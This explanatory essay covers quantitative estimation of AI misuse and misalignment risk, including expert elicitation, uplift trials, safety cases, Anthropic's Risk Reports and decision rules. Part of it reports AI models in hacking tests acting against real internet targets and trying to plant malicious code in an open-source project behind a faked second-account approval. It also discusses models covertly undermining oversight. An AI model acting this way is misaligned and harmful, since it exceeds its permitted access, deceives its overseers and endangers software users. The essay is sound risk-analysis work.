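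For a rare catastrophe, the same arithmetic gives a probability. If assessors expect two attempts a year at a mass-casualty attack, each with a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 1%. One attempt every five years with a 5% chance of success gives the same answer. A decision-maker who sees only the 1% can't tell whether the danger comes from many weak attackers or a few capable ones. The difference matters because a filter may stop weak attackers much more easily.

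### Carrying the uncertainty through

Suppose the assessors think the new success rate could be anywhere from 6% to 15%, with 8% as their best guess. Thirty attempts would then produce between 1.8 and 4.5 successful frauds, and the added harm before safeguards would range from $40 million to $175 million. The best guess of $70 million is much closer to the bottom of that range than to the top.

Usually several inputs are uncertain, so assessors use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would give a range too wide to be useful, because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

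A small version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the success rate is 6%, 8% or 15% and the number of attempts is 25, 30 or 40, with every value equally likely. Across the nine combinations, added harm ranges from $25 million to $250 million. The middle result is still $70 million, but the average is about $103 million because the high results are much further from the middle than the low ones. An assessor who only multiplied the best guesses would understate the expected harm by about a third.

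### What happened when researchers asked experts

SaferAI, a research organization, set out a general version of this method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does, and multiplied these to get an expected annual loss in dollars. They took the baselines from case studies, police data and security companies' reports, most of which date from before criminals used AI widely.

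Uplift was harder to estimate because no records link a model's test results to crimes. An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), argued that the first AI risk models would have to rely heavily on expert judgement, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for some of its estimates. Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for collecting such judgements while limiting the ways people mislead themselves and one another.

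Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The experts saw a series of increasingly hard hacking tasks and estimated what each input would be if criminals had an AI able to do that task. They gave a best guess, a plausible range, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The group then discussed the answers in a workshop run by superforecasters, after which each expert answered again alone. One round could require 50 estimates from each person.

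The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about chances of success, and this disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people who know they are outliers should. The average correlation was 0.38, but it was 0.08 for one expert, who hardly did this, and 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

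The researchers' simulation picked one expert at random, drew every input from that expert's ranges, calculated the loss, and repeated the process with another random pick. This meant one expert's pessimistic answers were never averaged or combined with another's optimistic ones, so the spread of the results still showed the experts' disagreement.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented specialists. They could compare its answers with those of human experts only for ransomware attacks on small firms. In that scenario, the model's estimates of the probability of success were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

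In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline, most of all for amateur phishing. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, it appeared to lower the loss. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and cutting the high end off a lopsided range lowers its average even if the actual risk hasn't fallen. None of the four inputs was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios. Expected losses rose again when the researchers assumed an AI that could do the hardest tasks in their series, an assumption that may be closer to the truth a year later.

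Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of the calculation, reasoning that determined attackers could still get around them. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the gap between simulated and human experts is reason enough to agree. They think the results can still help set priorities, such as which kind of attack to defend against first. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI had earlier argued that the first estimates for nuclear plants were also poor, and improved because experts had to publish their methods and outsiders could criticize them.

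Other researchers estimate how much AI lowers an attacker's costs at the hardest steps of an attack. Ziosi and colleagues credit this approach to Rodriguez and others. Costs are easier to observe than success rates, but someone still has to judge how many more attacks lower costs would cause.

### Bayesian networks

Murray and colleagues stored each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every uncertain quantity is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks because they can combine test results, crime statistics and expert opinion, and because a computer can update every probability in them when new evidence arrives.

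In the fraud example, the chance of deceiving an employee might depend on whether the model writes as persuasively as an expert. The assessors think there is a 60% chance that it does. If so, half of all attempts will deceive the employee, and if not, the rate will stay at the baseline of 25%. The overall chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25%, which is the 40% in the table.

Now the company tests the model's writing. An expert-level model would pass the test 90% of the time and a weaker one 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is expert-level becomes

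(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%.

The chance of deceiving an employee then rises to about 45%, the chance that a whole attempt succeeds rises to about 9%, and the added harm before safeguards rises from $70 million to about $86 million. If the model had failed the test, the added harm would have dropped to about $38 million. The assessors can do this calculation before they run any test, and start with the test that could change the estimate most.

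Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing, with nodes for how well the AI writes and how well the email filter works. These lead to a final node for whether an employee opens the malicious message. The network is only an illustration, since they didn't consult a panel of experts or estimate an actual risk. The evidence they collected shows why real numbers would be hard to supply. In one experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on automated phishing messages, about as many as clicked on messages by human experts, while 12% clicked on ordinary phishing messages. But the same researchers found that an AI model could detect 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms, so the net effect depends on how many firms use such a detector. An industry group counted four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, although ChatGPT only appeared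 about halfway through that period. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats because fear helps sell security products.

Nobody can check such a network against real catastrophes, so they propose weaker tests, such as whether specialists recognize the attack it describes and whether it would have predicted later incidents. They also note that the network's nodes and arrows, as well as its numbers, need regular updates because attackers change their methods.

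### What a trial with novices can supply

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. In an uplift trial, researchers give the same task to people with and without AI and compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five biology tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial is evidence about uplift without that safeguard.

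The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If a stage succeeds 6.6% of the time without AI, this interval is consistent with a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with it. An assessor who reads "no significant difference" as "no uplift" ignores this uncertainty. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

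Other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. A later analysis, which pooled the tasks because so few people had finished, estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That whole range is a better input to a risk model than 0.79 or 1.

The trial was also a rare test of expert forecasts. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. But the ratio between the two forecasts, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so we can't tell from the result how much of the error came from misjudging the difficulty of the work and how much from misjudging the help that AI gives.

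Uplift appears much larger in computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares this result with other trials since 2023, several of which found no significant uplift. Assessors therefore need a separate figure for each stage, because the fourfold gain would probably overstate the risk in hands-on work and the laboratory result would understate it in planning.

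The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models are improving and people are getting better at using them. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and none of them was trying to hurt anyone. A trial like this can provide a range for uplift at certain stages, for one kind of user and one generation of models, but not the number of attackers or their chance of getting through the other stages.

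### Putting probabilities on a safety case

The argument in a safety case starts with a main claim, usually that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim is divided into smaller claims that together imply it, each supported by evidence. Assessors can then estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true.

In the fraud example, the main claim might be that the model, with its filter, adds no more than $50 million a year in losses. It follows from three smaller claims:

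- Without the filter, the model would add at most $150 million a year. The assessors give this 78%, because seven of the nine combinations in the simulation stay below that figure.
- The filter stops at least two-thirds of the criminals from getting useful help. After testing it, they give this 90%.
- Nobody steals the model's weights and runs it without the filter. They give this 95%.

If the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.78 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 67%. If they aren't independent, the probability is still at least 63%, because the chance that at least one claim fails can't exceed 22% + 10% + 5%, or 37%. It is at most 78%, the probability of the least certain claim. More evidence would help most on the first claim. Certainty about that claim would raise the total from 67% to about 86%, while certainty that nobody will steal the weights would raise it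 only to 70%.

The 67% measures confidence in the argument, so the other 33% is not the probability of a disaster. If the main claim is false, the model might add $55 million or $500 million in harm, so the safety case should describe how severe the harm could be.

A second safeguard can raise confidence considerably if it works independently of the first. Suppose the filter has a 10% chance of failing, account monitoring has a 20% chance, and either one would be enough to stop an attack. If the failures are independent, both fail only 2% of the time. But if the same team tested both against the same list of tricks, one trick missing from the list could defeat both, and the chance that both fail could be as high as 10%.

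### The weakest inputs

The number of attackers is hard to establish even for ordinary crime. Murray and colleagues point out that criminals reveal little about their failed attempts, and victims often keep quiet or never notice an attack. If nobody has yet tried a certain kind of attack, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by an uplift ratio still gives zero, so assessors have to guess the number of attackers directly. The estimate of harm depends heavily on this number. If the fraud model attracted enough criminals to make 60 attempts a year instead of 30, the added harm before safeguards would be $190 million instead of $70 million.

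Intent is even harder to estimate, because a trial can measure what people can do but not how many want to do it. The model can also change intent, since more people are tempted by a crime when it is easier and fewer when they are more likely to be arrested. So few people may have both the wish and the persistence to carry out a mass killing that overlooking one or two makes the estimate several times too low.

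Errors about how stages depend on one another are easier to overlook. Suppose that at half of all firms, which have lax controls, criminals get the payment approved 70% of the time and then move the money in time 90% of the time. At the other half, each stage succeeds only 10% of the time. The averages are the 40% and 50% in the table, which multiply to 20%. But the chance of getting through both stages is 63% at the lax firms and 1% at the strict ones, an average of 32%. The success rate without the model would then be 8% instead of 5%, so the error is as large as the uplift that the assessors are trying to measure. Assessors could find this mistake in the baseline by checking it against records of past frauds, but there are no such records for a model that the company hasn't released. Murray and colleagues try to avoid the problem by asking for the chance of each stage given that the one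 before it succeeded, which is the right question but a harder one for experts to answer.

Finally, assessors can only add up the scenarios they have listed. Murray and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that had been common in the past and dropped those they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This makes sense when data are scarce, but a capable enough AI model could make the dropped attacks realistic. They acknowledge that their scenarios don't cover all cyber risk and that new kinds of attack would need a different method. Anyone who compares such a total with a risk limit is therefore treating every unlisted scenario as having no risk, and the risk model itself could also be wrong.

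## Stating an estimate in words or in numbers

Assessors can give a decision-maker their estimate in words, such as "very low", or as a number, such as "1 in 10,000 within a year of release". A manager who reads "very low" learns that the assessors aren't very worried, but she can't tell whether they would have used the same words for 1 in 100. With the number, she can work out that ten similar releases would together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and consider whether she would still go ahead if the assessors were wrong by a factor of ten. But the number may also mislead her, because "1 in 10,000" sounds calculated even when it is a judgment that a few people agreed on in a meeting.

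### How readers interpret the words

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbours that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate and later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

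Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed range. "Almost certainly not", for example, would mean about 7%, give or take five points. Many of his colleagues resisted, but American intelligence agencies now have such a scale. Under their 2015 standards for analysts, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%.

Readers can misinterpret probability words even when a published scale defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, defines "very likely" as above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people sentences from one of the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the panel had in mind. The answers were much closer to 50% than the panel's definitions, even among people who could look those definitions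 up. Answers were more accurate when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages.

In a 2012 study of Americans, people's readings of probability words also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Inside a company, a product manager and a safety researcher who both read "low" could easily each take it to mean roughly the risk they already believed in.

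The existing scales are also too coarse for catastrophes. The climate panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it applies to both 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 million. The difference between those two probabilities hardly matters for a rainfall forecast, but for an event that might kill millions of people, it could decide whether a company should go ahead.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

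Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August. Each assesses the risk that remains after safeguards for all of the company's models, including those that only its staff use. The 186-page August report covers events up to 15 July. It focuses on Mythos 5, the company's most capable released model, and Model 2, a slightly stronger one that Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release.

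The table gives Anthropic's February ratings directly. It takes the August ratings from two commentaries, the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Threat | What Anthropic fears | February | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August | A model with access to an organization's systems tampers with them, or with its decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible | Low |
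| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or helps AI systems with dangerous goals | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups use a model to get them | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-funded groups create weapons that do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

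Three of the four ratings are one step higher in August, but nobody outside the company can tell how big a step is. Mowshowitz, who read the whole August report, knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium".

The first rating stayed at "very low" even when Anthropic thought the risk had risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The February rating was almost identical, although it covered a newer model. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that could find serious software flaws on its own, and called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". If Anthropic had been using numbers, it would have had to report a higher one for Mythos Preview.

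Anthropic's numbers for automated research measure ability rather than risk. One of its tests, CoBench, uses problems that its staff have already solved and measures how often a model can find the root cause. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. These scores show progress towards that level, but Anthropic describes the danger of reaching it only as "low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low" for this threat.

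### A formula that ends in a word

The August report's treatment of misalignment looks like the preparation for a numerical estimate. Misalignment here means that something in a model's processing is unethical, illegal or contrary to what its developer intended, and affects or could affect what it does. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, sets out the structure. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misalignment after its safeguards have done their work. It divides most of this risk among three kinds of misalignment, and for each kind

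risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. The first is misalignment that it already has reason to think exists. The other two are unknown and severe. One arises in a wide range of situations, so tests should reveal it, while the other depends on a particular context that the tests may never have reproduced. Anthropic then grades the factors in words.

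| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not graded | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, judged together with harm | Low, judged together with probability | Low |

Nobody can multiply these entries without first assigning numbers to the words. Known misalignment has a probability of 100%, and harm can be measured as the chance of causing a catastrophe. If "low" means 1%, the risk is 1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If "low" means 10%, the risk is 1 in 100. Both readings are invented, but because "low" enters the calculation twice, a tenfold difference in what it means becomes a hundredfold difference in the result.

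The grades are also inconsistent with each other. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment separately, as "low". The overall risk includes that risk, so, as Mowshowitz points out, it has to be at least "low" too. Yet the company writes that its arguments probably still support "very low" for the overall risk. Perhaps "low" stands for something smaller when it describes a part than when it describes the whole, but then the word has two meanings in one document. Numerical estimates would have made the problem easy to notice.

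Words also make it harder to see how the factors depend on one another. Much of the argument rests on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine deliberately the oversight that the company relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Invented numbers show how much that matters. Give the claim a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 1% chance of severe hidden misalignment, and safeguards miss 10% of the harm. If it is false, these figures are 10% and 90%. Weighting the two cases gives

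0.9 × (1% × 10%) + 0.1 × (10% × 90%) ≈ 1%

of the harm that severe misalignment could do. An assessor who averaged each factor first, the mistake in the fraud example, would get only about a third of this. Nearly all of the true total comes from the case in which the models can hide what they are doing. A decision-maker who saw this calculation would know to spend money on testing for covert capabilities first.

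### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic attributes the change in its misalignment rating to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to the security blog, the most important disclosure came from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. In late July, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It had removed their normal safeguards and given them internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, a model tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project by hiding it inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to make it look as if someone had approved the change.

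Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its report, so it knew that its model had done something alarming, but not which of its own arguments, if any, was wrong. It left the arguments unchanged and raised the rating because it was less sure of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* slightly oversimplifies by describing this as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence. The incidents were evidence that Anthropic's understanding of its models might be incomplete. But Anthropic hadn't discovered a new way for the models to cause a catastrophe, or found that a known one was more likely.

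Raising a rating on these grounds can look like extra caution on top of the real estimate. Under Anthropic's own definition it is more than that. Say that assessors think the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, each equally likely. The average is about 1 in 2,700. Then an incident makes them less sure of the upper limit, and they replace 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 100. Their middle value is still 1 in 10,000, but the average is now about 1 in 300, nine times what it was. Since Anthropic measures risk by expected harm, and expected harm depends on the average, greater uncertainty about how bad things could be raises the risk itself. (The numbers are invented.)

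Readers can't tell from a rating in words whether the assessors' best guess went up or their range got wider. The company might need stronger safeguards if the best guess went up, but if the range got wider, it might learn more by spending a month on the transcripts.

The word also hides a disagreement. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the misalignment section, with access to internal documents and messages, and published the review. The Next Web quotes the model's statement that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Mowshowitz, from outside the company, leaned towards "medium". Anthropic had to choose between two words, whereas a range could have included both sides' figures and shown readers whether they differed by a factor of two or a hundred.

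### A rating changed after the fact

The rating for known chemical and biological weapons changed for a different reason. Anthropic first deployed models with filters that block requests for help with such weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted them, often not well enough to keep out even an unsophisticated attacker.

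A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught, so nobody noticed for eleven months. Anthropic later used another of its models to search the stored conversations, and the search flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and contractors whose job was to test the model with dangerous requests had produced another 378. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few discussed topics that could have peaceful or harmful uses.

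The February report came out while the filters were off. Anthropic now writes that it hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk at the time, and that the risk in February was "low" rather than "very low". The company was right to change the rating even though it found no harm, because an estimate of what could happen should depend on which protections were working.

The February report had accounted for unfiltered use by users Anthropic had vetted and through a weaker model, but not by the contractors. With a numerical estimate, Anthropic could have listed the groups it counted and given two figures, such as 1 in 10,000 if the list was complete and 1 in 1,000 if it omitted a large group (these numbers are also invented). When the omission was discovered, readers could have used the second figure. Anthropic also concluded that it probably has more undiscovered problems of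 this kind than it had thought. Ord and colleagues recommend making this allowance for a flawed argument, and it applies to every rating in the report that depends on a safeguard working as described.

### The cost-benefit test

In February, Anthropic concluded from its low risk ratings that continuing to develop and deploy its models would "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because this would keep it in a position to do useful things. The August report reached the same conclusion, according to a news item carried by Webull, a share-trading platform. Mowshowitz lists some of the benefits Anthropic claims, such as delaying Mythos Preview's release so that defenders could fix software first, backing some safety laws and publishing what it learns about risk.

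A cost-benefit test compares expected damage with benefits, and the ratings don't give an amount for either. Suppose a catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage and the company's continued work is worth $50 billion a year to society. If "low" means a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the expected damage is $2 billion a year and the company passes easily. If it means 1 in 100, the expected damage is $200 billion a year and the company fails badly. These amounts are invented, and the benefits Anthropic lists would be very hard to price. Anthropic's conclusion is a judgement about strategy, which may be sound but can't be checked like a calculation.

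Anthropic had some of the numbers it would need. Mowshowitz reports that the August section on new biological weapons gives ranges for three steps: a 1 to 10% chance that any given well-resourced group tries to make one, a 1 to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the chance of a catastrophe would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the totals he quotes.

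The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, and Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low. In particular, he argues that states have attempted such programmes more often than the first step implies. He can make that objection only because Anthropic stated that step as a number.

The range also shows how much the word "low" can cover. Anthropic expects such a catastrophe to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. It estimates that a 1% annual chance of another event as bad as COVID-19 would mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The top of the range, 0.2% a year, would therefore mean at least twice that expected damage. The figures appear to describe the whole threat, not just the part that Anthropic's models add, so they don't define the company's rating. But a board member who read only "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" would be unlikely to guess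 that the expected damage could be hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### The case for numbers

Numbers make it possible to compare estimates. If one company calls a risk "low" and another calls a similar one "medium", nobody can tell which company is more worried. Words can also hide the difference between a company's own options, such as releasing a model now or after another month of work on the filter. The risk might be called "low" in both cases, even if the extra month would cut it by three-quarters.

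Numerical estimates can also be checked for accuracy, at least on smaller questions that resolve soon. Anthropic's statement that more unknown safeguard failures are likely would be easy to turn into a forecast, such as a 40% chance of finding another safeguard gap of at least a month before the next report. Six months later, readers would know whether it had happened.

The third reason to use numbers is accountability. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic rewrote the threshold that calls for more protection against new biological weapons. The threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The company may have had good reasons for the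 change. But readers have to compare the two phrases carefully to see that the new one is more permissive, which would be obvious if a limit had gone from 1% to 2%.

### The case against them

The main objection to numbers is false precision. Readers may take a figure of 1 in 10,000 to mean that the assessors could distinguish it from 1 in 5,000, which they can't do for most catastrophic risks. Senior staff may then compare it with an equally uncertain figure and treat the difference as real. Assessors who use a word instead are often being honest about how little they know.

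Stating a number may also create legal trouble for a company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. A lawyer could show a jury a document in which a company put the chance of mass death at 1%, and argue that the company knew the risk. The words "low but not negligible" would also be evidence that the company foresaw the harm, but they are less memorable. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer words, even if its risk assessors prefer a number.

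The legal risk of stating a number is mostly an objection to publishing it. The executive deciding on a release needs to know whether the assessors mean 1% or 0.01%, even if the public version uses only a word. Keeping the figure internal doesn't remove the legal risk, since courts can order companies to hand over documents. But an executive who avoids asking for the number so that nobody can hold it against her later makes a worse decision to protect herself.

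Estimates can also be misquoted. Numbers get repeated without their conditions, as Compton's "three in one million" was, and journalists would probably quote only the top of a range. Estimates in words are misreported too. Anthropic includes misalignment among its catastrophic risks, and wrote in February that the potential harm was nearly as big as that of its other top threats. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described misalignment as a category of "smaller hazards", separate from catastrophic harms, and SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the mistake. The security blog reports that the rating for automated research "stays" at low, although the February table lists it as "very low".

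Giving a range and stating its conditions partly answers these objections. The invented company's assessors could write that the risk is "low (0.2% to 5%, best guess 1%)", and state the harm, period and conditions in the same sentence. That would be hard to mistake for a precise measurement. Budescu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the figures should appear beside the word rather than in a table of definitions at the front. But the sentence would be just as useful to a hostile lawyer as a single figure, and a careless journalist could still quote only the "5%".

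Some assessors will say that they can't give even a range, but they can still say which probabilities they would rule out. If they can agree only that the risk is between one in a million and one in ten, they should tell the manager that before she approves the release. She wouldn't learn it if they just called the risk "low".

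## Rules that turn an estimate into a decision

A manager who has a range of probabilities still needs a rule for deciding yes or no. She could refuse any risk above a fixed limit, or weigh the expected harm against the expected benefit. She could have the risk reduced until further reductions cost too much, assume the worst until the evidence rules it out, or wait and find out more. These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model, because each depends on a value judgement that assessors can't make for her.

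### An estimate to try them on

Suppose assessors have estimated how much the release of a new model would add to the yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people. Their median is 1 in 100,000, which means they think the true figure is as likely to be above that as below it. They are 95% sure that it is below 1 in 5,000. They describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the chance follows a bell curve. They therefore think their median is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. (All the figures for this company are invented.)

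The 95th percentile is 20 times the median, which gives the spread of the bell curve:

σ = ln(20) / 1.645 ≈ 1.82.

The mean then follows:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2) ≈ (1 / 100,000) × 5.25 ≈ 1 in 19,000.

As in the fraud example, the highest possible values pull the mean up, here to about five times the median. The mean is also the overall probability of the event, so someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2% should give the event a 1% probability. The expected number of deaths is 10,000/19,000, or about 0.5 a year.

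### A fixed limit

Under a fixed risk threshold, the company goes ahead only if the risk estimate is no higher than a limit it chose beforehand. Suppose the limit is 1 in 50,000 a year. The model passes if managers compare the limit with the median, but fails if they use the mean or the 95th percentile. A company that publishes a limit without naming the statistic can therefore still decide the result later by choosing which statistic to use. The mean is the natural choice because it is the overall probability, and under it the company may not release the model.

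A company can also meet a risk limit by counting its models separately. Five models that each add slightly less than 1 in 50,000 to the probability of catastrophe together add almost 1 in 10,000. The limit should therefore apply to the total risk from everything the company runs.

This rule doesn't take benefits into account, so a model that speeds up vaccine research and one that writes better advertisements get the same answer if they carry the same risk. That is partly a strength, since a company can nearly always find large benefits in its own product. Setting the limit is a value judgement. Somebody has to decide that a 1 in 50,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is tolerable and a 1 in 40,000 chance isn't, and having better risk assessors wouldn't help with that decision.

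### Expected cost against expected benefit

A company that uses this rule releases the model if

*B* > *P* × *H*,

where *B* is the yearly benefit of releasing it, *P* is the mean probability of the catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would do. Suppose the benefit is $500 million a year. The company values each death at $10 million, which is in the region of the figures American government agencies use when they assess safety rules. Then *H* is $100 billion, the expected cost is about $5.25 million a year, and the company releases the model. The benefit is about 95 times the cost, so the catastrophe would have to count as a loss of more than $9.5 trillion to reverse the answer.

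Under this rule, almost any profitable product will pass if the probability of catastrophe is small enough, even when the catastrophe is enormous. The calculation treats 10,000 deaths in one event as 10,000 times as bad as one death, although a disaster on that scale could also overwhelm hospitals or bring down a government. It also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a gain to the company's customers can offset a death among people who never used the model. A company can accept these value judgements without noticing because they look like arithmetic.

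The result also depends heavily on the high end of the estimate, which assessors know least about. In this example, 57% of the expected deaths come from the 5% chance that the risk is above 1 in 5,000. If the assessors kept their median but moved the 95th percentile from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, expected deaths would rise from about 0.5 to about 5 a year. The release would still pass easily, but the company might find it worth paying for a safeguard that it would otherwise have rejected.

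### As low as reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if the employer can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

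The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, combines the principle with two levels of risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Above the upper level, a risk is intolerable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below the lower one, it is small enough that the regulator won't usually ask for more. Between the two, the operator may go ahead once the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. In other words, it must adopt each available measure unless

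cost of the measure > *k* × value of the harm it prevents,

where *k* is greater than 1. The regulator sets no single value of *k*. Guidance for its nuclear inspectors started from 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

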